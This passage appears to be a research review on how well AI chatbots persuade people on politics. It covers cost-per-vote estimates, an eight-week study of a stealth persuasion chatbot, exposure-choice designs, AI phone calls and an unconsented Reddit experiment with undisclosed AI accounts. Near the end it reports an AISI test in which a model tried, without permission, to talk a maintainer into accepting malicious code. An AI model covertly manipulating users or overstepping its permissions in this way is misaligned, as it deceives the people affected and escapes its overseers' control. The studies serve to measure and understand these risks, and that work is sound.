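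| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect, percentage points | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its effect outside the study and that a video would keep only 1%. In the survey experiment, the chatbot and a video each raised support by about 5 points after five weeks.

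The 1% comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, who estimated how much of a video's effect would survive in a real campaign. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Using the median instead of the minimum lowers the cost of a vote won by video from $100 to about $7. The $100 is also based on practitioners' estimate that advertising costs $50 per thousand views, but Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. At those prices a vote would cost $5 to $16, even if the video kept only 1% of its effect.

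The chatbot's estimated cost per vote can only rise, unless people who chat voluntarily are more persuadable than the paid participants. To cost less than $100 per vote, the chatbot would have to keep at least 48% of its experimental effect with people from Prolific, and at least 74% with people who answered the unpaid advertisement. The $53 estimate counts everyone who wrote at least one message, and it rises to $73 if only people who wrote at least two are counted.

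Chen and colleagues call the calculation a bounding exercise. It is useful as a rough limit on how well a chatbot could compete with a video, but it doesn't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to campaign.

The chatbot's total effect also depends on how many people it can reach. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid advertisement to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, if the response rate and the 5-point effect both held. That is an average effect of 0.04 percentage points among everyone shown the advertisement, close to the 0.05 points assumed for the video. On these assumptions, the chatbot would produce about as many votes as the video by having a much larger effect on far fewer people.

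### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in secret

People who would never answer an advertisement may already talk to a chatbot every day about other things. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during such everyday use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three arms for eight weeks. Participants in the stealth arm used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Those in the other two arms used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these arms also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

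| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The larger one is close to the average persuasive effect in the large UK experiments of 2025. Kalla found an effect of about the usual size when participants had to discuss the policy, and almost no effect when the chatbot had to wait for them to mention it. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

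The arms differed not only in whether participants could avoid the subject, but also in how much argument they received, how direct it was and when they received it, so the tenfold gap is not a measure of the selection bias in survey experiments.

Low exposure alone could explain the gap between the stealth and open arms. If 9% of the stealth arm discussed the policy, and the discussion moved them as much as the open conversation moved people, the average effect would be 0.09 × 0.36, or 0.03 standard deviations. The average would be about the same if everyone discussed the policy but covert arguments were only about a tenth as persuasive. A stealth chatbot would be dangerous on any subject people often ask about if the first explanation is right, but not if covert arguments are weak.

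Timing may also have contributed, because the open conversation came at the end, whereas a covert argument could have taken place weeks earlier. In the UK experiments, only about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If 25% of the stealth arm had discussed the policy early on and kept 40% of a 0.36 effect, the arm's final average effect would again be close to 0.034.

Secrecy itself is a less likely explanation. In one version of their experiment on conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. These participants' belief fell by 9.1 points, an estimated 1.8 points less than with the standard conversation, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. Disclosing the aim therefore made little detectable difference when the AI argued at full length in both versions. But a chatbot that has to hide its purpose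 may also have to argue less, which could make it less persuasive.

Until a participant first mentions the policy, the stealth chatbot and the unmodified one should behave identically, so the treatment cannot have affected who mentions it. An analyst could therefore compare only the participants who mentioned it in these two arms and still have a randomized comparison. This would estimate the effect of covert argument on people who receive it. The 0.034 figure appears to include everyone, which makes it an intention-to-treat effect.

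Over eight weeks, people have many chances to drop out. Under worst-case bounds, the 21-point effect would stay above zero unless each arm lost at least about 17% of its participants. The 1-point effect is so small that almost any missing data would matter. With 10% missing from each arm, it could be anywhere from −9 to 11 points. Even the top of that range is only about half the effect of the open conversation.

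### Letting some participants choose

An experiment can isolate the effect of choice by keeping the conversation the same and varying only whether the participant or the researcher decides if it takes place. Political scientists developed such designs to study partisan television, which people can also avoid.

In one version, researchers randomly divide participants into three arms. Everyone in one arm talks to the chatbot, nobody in another does, and people in the third choose between the chatbot and some other activity. Let T, C and F be the mean final ratings in these arms (treated, control and free choice), and let p be the share of the free-choice arm who pick the chatbot. Then

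effect among people who choose the chatbot = (F − C) / p

effect among people who avoid it = (T − F) / (1 − p)

The first formula again gives the complier effect. The arm in which everyone talks to the chatbot also shows the effect on people who would have refused, which the hospital experiment could not show.

In this invented example, 20% of participants choose to talk to the chatbot, and doing so moves them by 4 points. The other 80% would move by 10 points if they talked to it. If the control arm averages 50, the arm where everyone talks to the chatbot averages 58.8 and the free-choice arm averages 50.8. The formulas recover the effect on those who choose the chatbot, (50.8 − 50) / 0.2 = 4 points, and on those who don't, (58.8 − 50.8) / 0.8 = 10 points. The average effect in a forced-exposure experiment would be 8.8 points, more than twice the effect on the people who would choose to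 use the chatbot.

Like any complier estimate, the first one is imprecise when few people choose the chatbot. With p at 0.9%, as it was for the paid advertisement, a margin of error of 1 point on F − C becomes more than 100 points. The method also assumes that a conversation would affect the people who chose it just as much if they had been required to take part. This may not hold, because someone who resents the assignment may be harder to persuade.

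Researchers can get a more precise estimate by asking everyone beforehand which activity they would prefer, then randomising participants either to choose an activity or to be assigned one. In the assigned arm, some of the people who said they would prefer the chatbot talk to it and others do something else. Comparing the two directly gives the chatbot's effect on people who say they would prefer it. But people do not always choose what they said they would. The free-choice arm shows how often this happens, and researchers can use it to calculate how much the mismatch could change the estimate.

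In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used designs like these with clips from American cable news. They found that partisan programmes had less effect when people could watch entertainment instead. When they made everyone watch them, people who would have preferred entertainment reacted more strongly than regular news viewers.

Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues combined stated preferences, free choice and assignment in *Persuading the Enemy* (2019). They found that partisan media can polarise both their regular audience and people who would not normally watch them. Programmes from the opposing side could also bring the two audiences closer.

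If chatbots work like partisan television, the people who avoid them may be at least as persuadable as the people who seek them out. Experiments could then overstate both how many people a chatbot reaches and how much it persuades them. But the election experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest the opposite. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, and they are presumably more likely to open a campaign's chatbot. Participants couldn't choose whether to talk to the AI, however, so the experiments can't show whether people who seek out chatbots are more persuadable than people who avoid them.

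### Telephone calls and an online forum

Researchers can also try to persuade people through a channel they already use, such as the telephone. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study of about 4,300 Americans, an AI talked to participants by telephone and tried to change their views on a political topic. The study compared male and female voices and found no significant difference in how well they persuaded people. According to the Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), the topics were spending on defence and on aid to the poor, the calls lasted two to three minutes, and on average people moved towards the position the AI argued for.

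This resembles a campaign's phone bank, except that these people had joined a study before the phone rang. The researchers had told them in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, and measured their views again after the call. A voter who gets an unexpected call from a machine can hang up. The paper does not report how the researchers recruited participants or what share of them answered, so we can't tell from the study how many people a campaign would reach.

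Outside researchers ran an experiment on Reddit without recruiting participants. They placed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts debated members who did not know they were talking to an AI. The researchers stopped the experiment after a backlash over its ethics, and Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed how the accounts presented their identities, claimed authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

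Because nobody gave consent, the experiment avoided the selection caused by consent forms and payment. Participants were also not on guard against an AI. But they had selected themselves by joining a forum devoted to changing people's minds. They may be unusually willing to reconsider, or may just enjoy arguing. A high success rate there would be weak evidence that an AI could persuade people who go online for other reasons.

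The forum also makes dropout hard to detect. Members can mark a reply that changed their view, but these marks don't distinguish people who stopped reading from people who read everything and disagreed. An archive of the AI's comments doesn't show what the same members would have thought without them, so it is better evidence of the AI's tactics than of their effect.

### Does low exposure limit the danger?

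Several writers argue that exposure is the main limit on AI persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world.

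Tadepalli's most relevant evidence comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which covers campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had moved by 9.4 points, the average in the large UK experiments, the average effect across all targeted voters would have been 0.16 points.

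Other parts of the argument are weaker. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and that Democrats then beat their polls by about four points in key races. But people don't converse with AI-generated advertisements. We also can't tell from the results how Republicans would have done without them, and polls can be wrong for many other reasons.

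Tadepalli also suggests that people who agree to join a study probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but some published results contradict this. Lin and colleagues found a large effect even among strong opponents of the Massachusetts ballot measure, and the believers in the Trump experiment were highly confident at the start.

In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, Lin's co-author on the election experiments, also describes getting people to engage as a high bar, but he still expects chatbots to play a growing part in campaigns. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that studies with enforced exposure don't address whether people consider AI outreach by campaigns legitimate. A voter who considers it illegitimate can ignore the chatbot, and may think less of the party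 that sent it.

One reason to take the experiments seriously is that many people already use chatbots. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate that six leading services had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and they expected the risk to rise as use spread. A company that wanted to influence its own users would not need ads to get them to talk to its chatbot. Kalla's result suggests that this advantage may matter little in politics if people rarely bring up politics, but that result covers one economic policy over eight weeks.

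Subjects that people do ask about, such as shopping, are different. In the shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot strongly affected which books people chose. Participants had come to choose a book, so the sales pitch was part of what they had asked for. The researchers had assigned them to the chatbot, so this effect was also measured under forced exposure. But shops can put a chatbot where customers will meet it anyway, and take-up could then be far higher than 0.9%. Take-up of the hospital chatbot reached 17% of visits even though using it was optional.

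A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an extremist group's chatbot reaches a million people, 0.9% of them reply, and it recruits 1% of those who do. The group gains 90 members, but they are only 0.009% of the people it reached, too few for any survey of the public to detect. If the people most open to the message select themselves by replying, the group doesn't have to look for them.

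The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such cases in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). They include extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment and state-linked workers who use AI-built identities to get jobs at Western companies. In one of AISI's own tests, a model working on a cybersecurity problem tried without permission to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer had not chosen to talk to a persuasive AI, and one success would have been enough to do damage. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

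*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. The article defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention. An AI that was good at those things would be better at getting people to listen, but an experiment that pays people to listen cannot measure that ability.
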